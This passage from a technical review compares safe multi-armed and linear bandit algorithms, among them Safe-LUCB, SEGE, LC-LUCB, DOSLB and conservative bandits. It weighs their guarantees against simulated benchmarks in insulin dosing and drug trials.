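A large multiplier delays the errors caused by a wrong model but doesn't prevent them. In the earlier example of a model with no term for elderly patients with kidney disease, the t-test passes the unsafe drug for these patients half the time after about 1,300 observations. The ellipsoid, with σ, S and λ all set to 1, reaches that rate after about 26,000.

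An ellipsoid gives needlessly loose bounds when the actions are unrelated. The running example fits the linear model if each of the five actions has its own weight. With 40 observations of each action, the lower bound from the ellipsoid is 1.16 below an action's average. Separate confidence sequences for the four untried actions, with the same total error rate of 5%, give lower bounds only about 0.55 below the average.

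### Safe-LUCB

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* presents Safe-LUCB, a version of UCB for linear models. The learner has to minimise a mean loss μ′x, where μ is the unknown weight vector, while keeping μ′Bx at or below a limit c. Because the matrix B is known, the learner needs no separate safety measurement. A power company that uses prices to manage demand could apply this method to learn how customers respond while keeping the load on the grid within its limits.

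The algorithm starts without any data, but it is given a bound S on the length of μ. The largest possible value of μ′Bx is therefore S times the length of Bx. Any action x for which this product is at most c is safe, whatever μ is, and these actions form the initial safe set. The set always contains the zero action, because c is positive and zero is assumed to be an available action.

Safe-LUCB then runs in two phases:

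1. For T′ rounds, it draws actions at random from the initial safe set and records the losses.
2. In every later round, it updates the ellipsoid for μ and finds all actions that satisfy the limit for every weight vector in it. Among these actions, it plays the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable weights in the ellipsoid.

The algorithm thus uses pessimistic estimates of safety and optimistic estimates of reward. With probability at least 1 − α, it never violates the safety constraint during the run.

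The random phase in Safe-LUCB limits lost reward. Ordinary UCB works because the best action is always available, so the highest optimistic estimate is at least as high as the best action's true reward. In Safe-LUCB, the current safe set may not include the best safe action, and the algorithm loses reward until it has learned enough to include it.

How long this takes depends on the safety gap Δ, the distance between the best safe action and the limit. If the designer knows that Δ is above some positive value, a random phase that grows with the logarithm of T is enough, and the regret grows no faster than √T · log T, as in linear bandits without a safety limit. If Δ is zero or unknown, the proven regret bound is T^(2/3) · log T. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is ten times √T. The paper leaves open whether another algorithm could improve on T^(2/3) when the gap is zero. It also proposes a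 variant that estimates the gap during the run and shortens the random phase accordingly, but doesn't analyze that variant's regret separately.

Even the favourable case requires a lot of data. Suppose there are five dimensions, unit noise and unit bounds, a B that leaves lengths unchanged, c = 0.5, Δ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, and the learner draws its random actions from the edge of the initial safe set. For a run of a million rounds, the published formula gives about 414,000 random rounds. A run of 300,000 rounds would end before the random phase did. The formula is a sufficient condition from a proof, so a shorter phase may work well in practice, but the regret theorem would no longer cover it.

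### SEGE

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), uses the reward itself as the safety outcome. Every action it plays should have a mean reward of at least b. It is given a default action whose mean reward is at least b₀, which is higher than b. The available actions form an ellipsoid, so any mixture of two actions is also available.

Each round has four steps:

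1. The learner updates its estimate of the weights and builds a confidence ellipsoid with error probability δₜ.
2. It finds the greedy action, which is the best one if the estimate is correct.
3. It plays the greedy action if the action's lower bound is at least b and the data contain enough information in every direction. The required amount grows like √t.
4. Otherwise, it explores by playing a mixture, with a share 1 − ρ of a safe action and a share ρ of a random one.

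The safe action in step 4 is the default at first. Once some action has a lower bound of at least b₀, the learner uses the action with the highest lower bound instead, so it gradually explores around better actions.

The share ρ must be small enough that even the worst random action can't lower the mixture's mean reward below b. If W is the longest half-width of the action set, the mean rewards of any two actions differ by at most 2SW, so any ρ below (b₀ − b)/(2SW) is safe. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, b₀ is 2.24, b is 80% of that, and S and W are both 1, which limits the random share to 22.4%.

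Each round's action is safe with probability at least 1 − δₜ, and the expected regret grows no faster than √T · log T. The expected number of exploration rounds grows like √T, as it does with an exploration rate of 1/√t, but here the exploratory actions also meet the threshold.

SEGE reaches this rate without knowing a safety gap because it uses the same outcome for reward and safety. The best action earns at least b₀, so its reward always exceeds the threshold b by a margin. This guarantee is lost when reward and safety are different outcomes, as when a drug with a strong benefit also has strong side effects.

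Khezeli and Bitar protect the whole run by shrinking δₜ so that the error probabilities of all rounds add up to at most δ. This is stricter than necessary. The ellipsoid theorem already covers every round at once, so a constant δₜ = δ gives the same guarantee. With the settings of the earlier example and a total error probability of 5%, their schedule would raise the multiplier in round 200 from 7.4 to 10.8.

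### Separate measurements of reward and safety

LC-LUCB, the main algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, fits the problem in this report more closely, because each round produces both a reward and a cost. The learner keeps one confidence ellipsoid for the reward weights and another for the cost weights. It also needs the reward r₀ and cost c₀ of a default action, with c₀ below the limit τ. If these values aren't known, the learner first plays the default action until it has good estimates of them.

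The set of available actions may change with the context, but it must contain every mixture of the default with an available action. For each action, the learner calculates the highest cost that the ellipsoid allows. If this is above τ, the largest safe share of that action in a mixture with the default is

(τ − c₀) / (highest plausible cost − c₀).

Suppose the default has a safety margin of +0.5 and the lower bound on a new action's margin is −1.5. The largest safe share for the new action is then 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 25%. When more data raise the lower bound to −0.5, the share increases to 50%, and once the bound reaches zero, the learner can play the new action alone.

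LC-LUCB plays the permitted mixture with the highest optimistic reward. The best safe action may not be among the permitted mixtures, so LC-LUCB enlarges the reward ellipsoid by a factor of 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), with mean rewards and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This ensures that some permitted mixture has an optimistic reward at least as high as the best safe action's true mean reward. If the default has a mean reward of 0.5 and a mean cost 0.1 below the limit, the factor is 11.

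The regret grows like d√T, ignoring logarithms, multiplied by 1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀), even if the best safe action is exactly at the limit. The problem is therefore hard when the default earns little (small r₀) or barely meets the limit (small τ − c₀). Pacchiano and colleagues prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. In a long enough run, every algorithm has problems on which its regret is at least (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²), so halving the default's safety margin quadruples this minimum.

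They also point out that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee when actions are unrelated, because the first dose of an untried drug may already violate the limit. In the running example, an algorithm that never takes this risk plays A for all 200 rounds. Confidence sets therefore make exploration safe only if actions share parameters and the learner can approach new actions in small steps.

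### Accepting some violations to learn faster

The DOSLB algorithm in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) permits every action that would be safe for at least one parameter value in the confidence set, rather than for every value. Among these actions, it plays the one with the highest optimistic reward. It needs no default action or initial safe set.

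Two sums measure the results. One adds up each round's shortfall in reward, and the other adds up the amount by which each round exceeds the safety limit. In each sum, a round that does better than required counts as zero, so good rounds can't make up for bad ones.

Under mild conditions, the total reward shortfall grows like log²T, while the total excess over the safety limit grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If we count only the excess beyond a tolerance ε in each round, this total also grows like log²T for any positive ε, and the algorithm doesn't need to know ε.

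Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep both original totals below the order of √T on every problem, even when all the other candidate solutions are clearly worse or clearly unsafe. Their proof uses a single drug whose reward equals its dose. For example, if the side effects are either 0.45 or 0.55 times the dose and the limit is 0.25, the best dose is either 0.56 or 0.45. Until the learner can tell the two cases apart, any dose between these values loses reward in the first case and exceeds the limit in the second. If the two side-effect rates differ by only about 1/√T, the learner can't distinguish them within the run. One of the two totals then grows by about 1/√T per round, reaching about √T after T rounds.

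They accept violations for practical reasons. In a drug trial, the limit might be a certain drop in a liver-function score, and a slightly larger drop has nearly the same effect on the patient. The limit also applies to the mean, so some patients exceed it even when the learner follows the rule perfectly. A pessimistic algorithm also has to stay near its initial safe set for a long time, which reduces its reward.

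The argument is weaker for someone who counts violations instead of adding up their sizes. Chen and colleagues show that, in all but about log²T rounds, DOSLB's action earns at least as much on average as the best safe action. They assume there is only one best safe action, so any other action that earns as much must be unsafe. When an unknown safety limit determines the best action, DOSLB therefore chooses an unsafe action in nearly every round, although most of these violations are small.

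With separate actions, violations can also be large. Suppose a doubly optimistic learner in the running example knows the mean rewards and tracks each action's safety with a 5% confidence sequence. Ignoring noise, it plays E for about 34 rounds, until E's upper bound falls below the threshold. It then plays D, which would take about 195 rounds to rule out, so it violates the safety constraint in all 200 rounds.

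### Protecting cumulative reward

Conservative bandits compare the learner's total reward with that of a baseline. If r(a) is the mean reward of action a, r₀ is the baseline's mean reward and g is the fraction of it that the learner may give up, the guarantee is

P(r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − g) · t · r₀ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the linear version by Kazerouni and colleagues, the learner finds the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate and calculates a lower bound on its total reward if it plays that action next. The learner plays the action if the bound meets the requirement and plays the baseline otherwise.

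The reserve the learner builds up in baseline rounds lets it try unrelated actions, which a per-round limit rules out. This is a good reason to prefer a cumulative guarantee when only total reward matters. The regret bound has the same order as SEGE's, √T · log T. Khezeli and Bitar note that if an algorithm keeps every round above (1 − g) · r₀ with high probability over the whole run, it also meets the cumulative requirement, but the reverse isn't true.

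*Prudent-Banker* drops the assumption that each action's results follow a fixed distribution. An adversary may choose the losses in advance, and results may arrive late. The algorithm's total expected loss exceeds that of a baseline policy by a nearly constant amount, however long the run. Over T rounds, its regret against the best single action in hindsight grows like √T plus the square root of the total delay.

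To achieve both, it mixes the baseline with an ordinary bandit learner. The learner starts with a tiny weight, which doubles whenever the data show that the baseline is doing worse by a large enough margin. Delayed losses could make the baseline look better or worse than it is, so the algorithm requires more evidence when there are delays.

The baseline has to give every action at least a fixed minimum probability. An earlier result by Lattimore, which the paper cites, shows why. An algorithm that loses at most a constant amount against a single fixed action has to play that action almost all the time, so it can't detect when another action becomes better. Its regret against the best action can then grow in proportion to T.

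This requirement makes the method unsuitable for a drug trial with potentially harmful treatments. If the baseline in the running example gave each action a probability of at least 5%, it would choose D or E, and so violate the safety threshold, in at least 10% of rounds.

The published constants are also too large for short runs. With five actions, a minimum probability of 5%, no delays and 10,000 rounds, the learner starts with a weight of about 0.02%. The weight doubles only when the estimated difference in total loss exceeds about 11,500, although the true difference can't exceed 10,000, so the algorithm would most likely play the baseline almost all the time.

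### When the noise depends on the action

All of these methods constrain means. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead limit the probability that the cost a patient actually experiences exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold for the mean by a fixed amount would achieve this if the noise were the same for every action, but it doesn't work when the noise depends on the action.

In their model, a dose a produces the cost

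C = g(a) · (x′μ + noise),

where x describes the patient and g is a known function that rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose. The dose multiplies both the mean cost and the noise. Suppose g(a) = a, the cost limit is 0.5 and the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5. One patient has a mean cost of 1 at the full dose, and another has 0.5. Doses of 0.225 and 0.45 give both patients the same mean cost of 0.225, less than half the limit. But the second patient's dose is twice as large, so the noise is too. The first patient exceeds the limit with a probability of about 0.7%, and the second with a probability of about 11%.

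Dragazis and Pacchiano permit a dose if

g(a) · (x′μ + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ is the noise scale and δ is the tolerated probability of exceeding the limit. At δ = 0.05, the largest permitted doses in the example are 0.225 and 0.29. The condition has to hold for every sub-Gaussian distribution, so it is stricter than necessary for normal noise. If the designer knew that the noise was normal, the doses could rise to 0.27 and 0.38.

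The algorithm sets the first dose by assuming the highest mean cost that the known bounds allow. After each round, it divides the observed reward and cost by g(a), which turns the data into an ordinary linear regression with constant noise. It builds one ellipsoid for the reward weights and another for the cost weights. For each new patient, it takes the highest plausible cost from the cost ellipsoid and finds the largest dose that meets the condition. It gives this dose if the optimistic reward is positive, and no dose otherwise. Its regret relative to the best policy that obeys the same limit grows like d√T, ignoring logarithms, and is larger when τ is small.

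Dividing by g(a) also makes early learning look easier than it probably is. In this model, a tiny dose reveals as much about a patient's response as the full dose, because the noise shrinks along with the effect. But when SEGE mixes a small share of a new action into the default, only the effect shrinks. Real trials also have measurement error that stays the same at small doses. Dividing by a small g(a) would magnify this error beyond the assumed noise scale, and the ellipsoid could be too small to support the safety guarantee.

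## Measured reward and safety in benchmark problems

A guarantee covers the worst problem that an algorithm's assumptions allow. Researchers use simulations to measure how much reward and harm the algorithm produces in more ordinary problems. The results depend heavily on which outcomes the researchers count.

### What to count

The table shows calculated averages for four learners in the running example. The second learner plays each action 10 times as a burn-in, then tests each new action once at the 5% level. For the other 150 rounds, it plays the highest-earning action that passed, or the default if none did. For simplicity, it is given the mean rewards and the noise level.

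| Learner | Reward per round | Violations in 200 rounds | Total shortfall below the threshold | Rounds on the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Burn-in, then a 5% test | 0.25 | 22 | 7 | 76 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 80 | 28 | 40 |
| UCB on reward alone | 0.85 | 168 | 71 | 6 |

Twenty of the second learner's 22 violations happen during the burn-in. Its violation rate is 11% over the whole run but 1.2% after the burn-in. A fair comparison therefore gives the rate for every round, or at least separately for the burn-in.

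Some experiments don't count safety violations during learning. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023), a bandit algorithm searches for the levels of sensor performance at which a simulated pendulum stays safe. After 5,000 episodes, it had found most of the safe levels and wrongly included one unsafe level. Unsafe episodes during the search are harmless in a simulator, but they would be the main concern with patients.

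The size of violations matters too, since a round of E falls 2.5 times as far below the threshold as a round of D. Chen and colleagues include size in their regret measure and argue that a plain count can grow very large because of safety gaps too small to detect in practice. But a low total size can still come from many small violations, so a comparison should report both the count and the total size.

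Violations tend to cluster within runs, so the precision of a measured rate depends mainly on the number of runs, not rounds. If a learner completes 10 runs without any violation, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a run contains a violation is still 26%. After 100 such runs, it is 3%. Distinguishing a true rate of 7% from a nominal 5% with 80% power takes about 820 runs.

### The default-only learner

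No learner is safer than one that always chooses the default action, but that learner has a regret of 100 in the running example. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* describes a similar case in medical screening, where testing every patient keeps the misclassification rate below any limit but can be prohibitively expensive.

A comparison should therefore include the default-only learner as a reference point. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) does this for a problem in which the learner offers two items each round and observes which one the user prefers. Its cumulative safety constraint requires that, after every round, the better items from all the pairs so far have a total score of at least a set share of what the default item would have scored.

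The unconstrained algorithm BT-IGW had a regret of about 465, but on average it violated the constraint for roughly the first 190 rounds. The constrained version never violated it, but its regret was 2.69 times as high, at about 1,250. The default-only learner's regret was about 3,090. On average, the constrained version's total score stayed at least 1.4% above the default's.

The constraint's effect on reward depended on how strict it was. When the learner could give up 5% or more of the default's score, the constrained version matched or beat the unconstrained one. In a second pair of algorithms, again only the unconstrained version failed the constraint, which it did for about 100 rounds.

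The experiments used tuned multipliers for the confidence sets, which the proofs don't cover, so these results don't confirm the theoretical guarantee. The constraint is also lenient because it depends only on the better item in each pair, averaged over time. A learner could offer one terrible item in every round and still satisfy it.

### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, we know of no experiment that compares the online propose-and-test rule with other bandit algorithms across several settings, though one may exist. The closest published experiments differ in important ways. Daedalus tests whole policies, while *CSPI-MT* and *SNPL* compare methods for making a single decision from a fixed dataset. The sequential test in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* runs online, but it treats actions as safe until the data show otherwise.

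The rule's reward and violation rate over a few hundred rounds are therefore known only from calculations like the one above, which assume normal noise and known mean rewards. The closest measured evidence comes from the experiments below, which tested other methods. They use different problems and definitions of safety, so their violation rates can't be used to rank the methods.

### Insulin doses over 15 to 450 rounds

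*ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021) gives the most detailed evidence from short runs. Its algorithm, also called ESCADA, recommends insulin doses before meals for people with type 1 diabetes. A dose is safe if it keeps blood glucose after the meal between 70 and 180 mg/dl, and the target is 112.5 mg/dl. The algorithm has to respect both limits because too much insulin pushes glucose too low and too little leaves it too high.

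ESCADA begins with a set of doses that a standard dose calculator considers safe. For each meal, it takes three steps:

1. It predicts the glucose level for every dose, with a confidence interval. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar doses and meals have similar effects.
2. It adds a new dose to the safe set if a nearby dose is already in the set and the new one would stay within both limits even in the worst case. The worst case depends on an assumed maximum for how quickly glucose changes with the dose.
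3. It considers the safe doses whose intervals contain the target and gives the one with the prediction closest to it. If no interval contains the target, it gives the safe dose with the widest interval, to learn more.

The experiments used a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients, 30 meals per patient and 15 doses per meal, or 13,500 doses per algorithm. The algorithms were given the variance of the measurement noise. In the single-meal setting, each algorithm restarted for every meal and had only 15 rounds. In the mixed setting, it rotated through all 30 meals and had 450 rounds per patient.

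TACO is ESCADA without the safe set. GP-UCB is a version of UCB that uses a Gaussian process. It needs a reward to maximise, so Demirel and colleagues tried three formulas that reward closeness to the target.

| Setting | Method | Glucose too high | Glucose too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single meal, 15 rounds | Dose calculator | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| | TACO | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| | ESCADA | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| | ESCADA, tuned calculator | 0.2% | 0.07% |
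| Mixed meals, 450 rounds | GP-UCB, worst reward formula | 17.9% | 26.2% |
| | GP-UCB, best reward formula | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| | TACO | 0.6% | 0.10% |
| | ESCADA | 0.6% | 0.05% |

In the single-meal setting, the safe set reduced the total violation rate from 6.7% to 1.8%. Most of the remaining violations occurred because the calculator sometimes put unsafe doses into the initial set. After Demirel and colleagues tuned the calculator for each patient, the rate fell to about 0.3%. The tuning reduced violations by a larger factor than the safe set did, but it requires knowledge of each patient that a real clinic may not have.

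Data from other meals had an even larger effect. TACO, which has no safety mechanism, had a violation rate of 0.7% in the mixed setting, lower than ESCADA's in the single-meal setting. With that much shared data, adding the safe set only cut the number of doses that pushed glucose too low from about 14 to 7 out of 13,500, and it increased regret, measured as the total distance from the target.

GP-UCB's results show how much a competing algorithm's performance can depend on its setup. On the same patients, its total violation rate was 44% with one reward formula and 9% with another. If the experiment had included only the worst formula, ESCADA's advantage would have looked five times as large.

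The averages also don't show how much patients differed. For ESCADA in the single-meal setting, the rate of high glucose averaged 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0% across patients, so a few patients probably had most of the violations.

ESCADA's doses are all provably safe with high probability if the initial set is safe. But the proof uses very wide confidence intervals. At an error probability of 5%, the formula gives a multiplier of at least 236 for the fifteenth dose, even if the data carry very little information (an information gain of 1). With intervals that wide, the safe set could hardly grow in 15 rounds, so the experiments presumably used narrower ones. If so, the low violation rates are an empirical finding about the narrower intervals and don't follow from the proof.

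Demirel and colleagues also gave a clinician 20 past records for each of five virtual patients and asked her to choose doses for 20 new meals per patient. She did slightly worse than the calculator. ESCADA, given the same records, did much better than both. The test was small and took place in the simulator, where the algorithm's smoothness assumptions may fit better than in real patients.

### Thompson sampling with a safety check

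*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) tests a much more permissive rule called TS-ASC. In each round, the learner draws one set of parameters that is plausible given the data so far and uses it to predict each action's reward and safety outcome. Among the actions whose predicted safety outcome is at most a set percentage below the default's, it plays the one with the highest predicted reward.

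This works like a safety test with a high error rate. An action right at the threshold passes about half the time. In the running example, if the learner draws a plausible margin for each action separately after 40 observations, the unsafe action D passes about 19% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a 5% safety test. But the safe action C also passes more often, 81% of the time instead of 35%.

The simulation had 100 actions described by four features, with linear reward and safety outcomes and normal noise. TS-ASC competed with two versions of the conservative algorithm by Kazerouni and colleagues, adapted to constrain the safety outcome. One version applied the constraint to the running total and the other to each round. Over 1,000 random problems, the results were as follows:

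| Algorithm | Regret | Violations of the per-round constraint |
|---|---|---|
| TS-ASC | Low | Slightly more than its rivals early on, occasional later |
| Cumulative version | Lowest | Over 40% of the time when the allowed decrease was large |
| Per-round version | Much higher | None |

The cumulative version's violations come from the definition of safety. As designed, this version kept the total above its limit by mixing actions with high and low safety outcomes.

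The difference between TS-ASC and the per-round version comes from the methods, though their settings contribute. The conservative algorithms used an error probability of 0.1%. Raising it to 5% would narrow the noise-dependent part of the interval by only about 18% after 200 rounds, according to the ellipsoid formula in the previous section with L and λ equal to 1. A larger cause may be how these algorithms compare actions. The published pseudocode, which covers the cumulative version, compares the lowest plausible safety outcome of the new action with the highest plausible outcome of the default, although there may be no single set of parameters that produces both. TS-ASC evaluates both actions under the same parameters.

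The problem also had little noise, which favours TS-ASC. The noise had a known standard deviation of 0.1, while the features and weights that determine the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. If the noise in the running example were that small, C would need two observations instead of 155 for an 80% chance of passing a 5% test. Parameter draws soon become accurate when noise is this low, and the high error rate at the threshold then affects few actions. With noise as large as in the running example, TS-ASC could keep playing unsafe actions for much longer.

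The allowed decrease set both the algorithm's safety check and the limit used to count violations, so violation rates at different settings are measured against different limits. On average, TS-ASC ended with a safety outcome 22% above the default's when the allowed decrease was 10%, and 31% above when it was 0.01%. Both are far above the limit, which suggests that the best safe action in these problems often met the limit by a wide margin.

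Chen and colleagues considered a similar random check for their own algorithm and rejected it. If the best safe action is exactly at the limit, a random draw excludes it in a constant share of rounds, however much data the learner has. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as they confirmed in simulations.

### A lung cancer trial where safety means consistency

*Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting* (Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster, 2019) simulated an adaptive trial using records of lung cancer patients who had received one of two treatments. Each time the learner chose a treatment, the simulation drew a random patient from that treatment's records and used that patient's survival time, sorted into ten categories, as the reward.

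Patients on treatment 2 survived longer on average because a few lived very long, but more of them died early than on treatment 1. The experiment scored each treatment by its mean minus its variance, which made treatment 1 the correct choice. The proposed algorithm, BESA+, performed better than five others, including UCB and Thompson sampling.

Much of that advantage comes from how the score is defined. Ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling look for the highest mean, so they choose treatment 2 more often as they gather data, and this score counts that choice as a mistake. Scoring the experiment by mean survival would have favoured them. Aboutalebi and colleagues point out that variance penalises unusually long survival as much as early death, and they designed BESA+ to work with other measures as well.

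The experiment has no safety threshold, so it doesn't measure how often each algorithm violates one. With the same records, a researcher could set a limit on the probability of early death and count how often each algorithm chose a treatment that exceeded it. This would also avoid penalising a treatment because some patients survive for a long time.

### A drug trial with 50,000 rounds

Chen and colleagues (2022) based their main simulation on a phase 2 trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The reward is whether a patient responds to the drug, and the safety outcome is whether the patient gets an infection. They treated the trial's observed rates as the true ones and set the infection limit at 21%. The last two columns of the table contain calculated values.

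| Dose | Response rate | Infection rate | Patients needed for an 80% chance of passing a 5% safety test | Patients on this dose among the first 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% | 380 | 25 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | (unsafe) | 22 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% | 1,470 | 43 |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | 1,000,000 | 42 |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | (unsafe) | 68 |

The best safe dose is 75 mg. The three algorithms in the simulation are all doubly optimistic, like DOSLB in the previous section. The first uses confidence bounds for both reward and safety, the second uses Thompson sampling for the reward, and the third uses Thompson sampling for the reward and a Bayesian bound for safety. The third, fully Bayesian version did best, though Chen and colleagues caution that the yes/no outcomes suited its starting assumptions.

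Averaged over 500 runs, both regret and unsafe plays stayed well below their theoretical bounds. At 50,000 rounds, the main terms of those bounds are about 1,480 for regret and 880 for unsafe plays, so fewer than 2% of patients received an unsafe dose. Giving everyone the placebo would have produced no unsafe plays, but about 5,450 fewer patients would have responded than if everyone had received 75 mg. Over a run this long, many people would prefer the doubly optimistic algorithms.

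The last column of the table shows how the version with confidence bounds divides the first 200 patients among the doses if we ignore noise. About 90 get an unsafe dose, slightly more than the 80 that random choice would give. The algorithm would need around 540 observations of the 300 mg dose to rule it out, and until then it tends to choose that dose because it has the highest response rate. The low violation rate at 50,000 rounds therefore doesn't apply to a trial with a few hundred patients.

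A safety test would protect those first patients better, but it would yield almost no useful information from 200 of them. Even the placebo would need about 380 patients for an 80% chance of passing, so the choice of placebo as the default would have to be based on outside knowledge. The 150 mg dose is safe by only 0.1 percentage points and would need about a million patients.

The count of unsafe plays also depends on the limit. Chen and colleagues chose 21% partly so that the count would level off within 50,000 rounds. At 20%, the 150 mg dose would be unsafe by less than one percentage point, and they expected to need 100,000 rounds just to get its share of plays below a third. The count of unsafe plays would be many times higher, even though the drug would be the same and patients would be no worse off.

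An algorithm can also stop choosing an unsafe dose for reasons unrelated to safety. The 25 mg dose is unsafe, but it also has the lowest response rate, and evidence of its poor response accumulates about five times as fast as evidence of its infection risk. In a separate simulation with three actions and 20,000 rounds, Chen and colleagues confirmed that regret depends on the larger of an action's two gaps, in reward or in safety. Making the smaller gap ten times smaller had little effect on regret. A benchmark in which most unsafe actions also have low rewards will therefore make an algorithm look safer than a benchmark like the running example, where the unsafe actions have the highest rewards.

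### Rivals with a different definition of safety

Chen and colleagues also compared their confidence-bound algorithm with two earlier ones, by Agrawal and Devanur (2014) and Pacchiano and others (2021). Both earlier algorithms choose a probability for each action and constrain average risk. The comparison used four actions, yes/no outcomes, 50,000 rounds and 100 runs, with a risk limit of 0.5.

In one version of the problem, the actions had mean rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each action's risk equaled its mean reward. Alternating between the second and fourth actions then gives the same average reward and risk as always playing the third. The earlier algorithms do not favor either plan, so their number of unsafe plays kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, a difference due entirely to how safety is defined.

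In the other version, the third action's reward was 0.6, so always playing it was best under either definition. The earlier algorithms still made at least 8,000 unsafe plays, while the doubly optimistic one made about 550. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the earlier algorithms having more options to explore, because they search over all mixtures of actions. This is a real difference between the methods, but the earlier algorithms weren't built for this task.

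Both versions place the best safe action exactly at the risk limit. A doubly optimistic algorithm handles this well because it keeps any action that might be safe. A valid 5% safety test would pass the best action at most 5% of the time, however many observations the learner had. A learner that relied on the test would spend most of its rounds on the second action. In the version with the higher reward, it would lose nearly 0.2 in reward per round, or close to 10,000 over the run. If the best action's risk were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the same test would pass it 80% of the time after about 150 observations.
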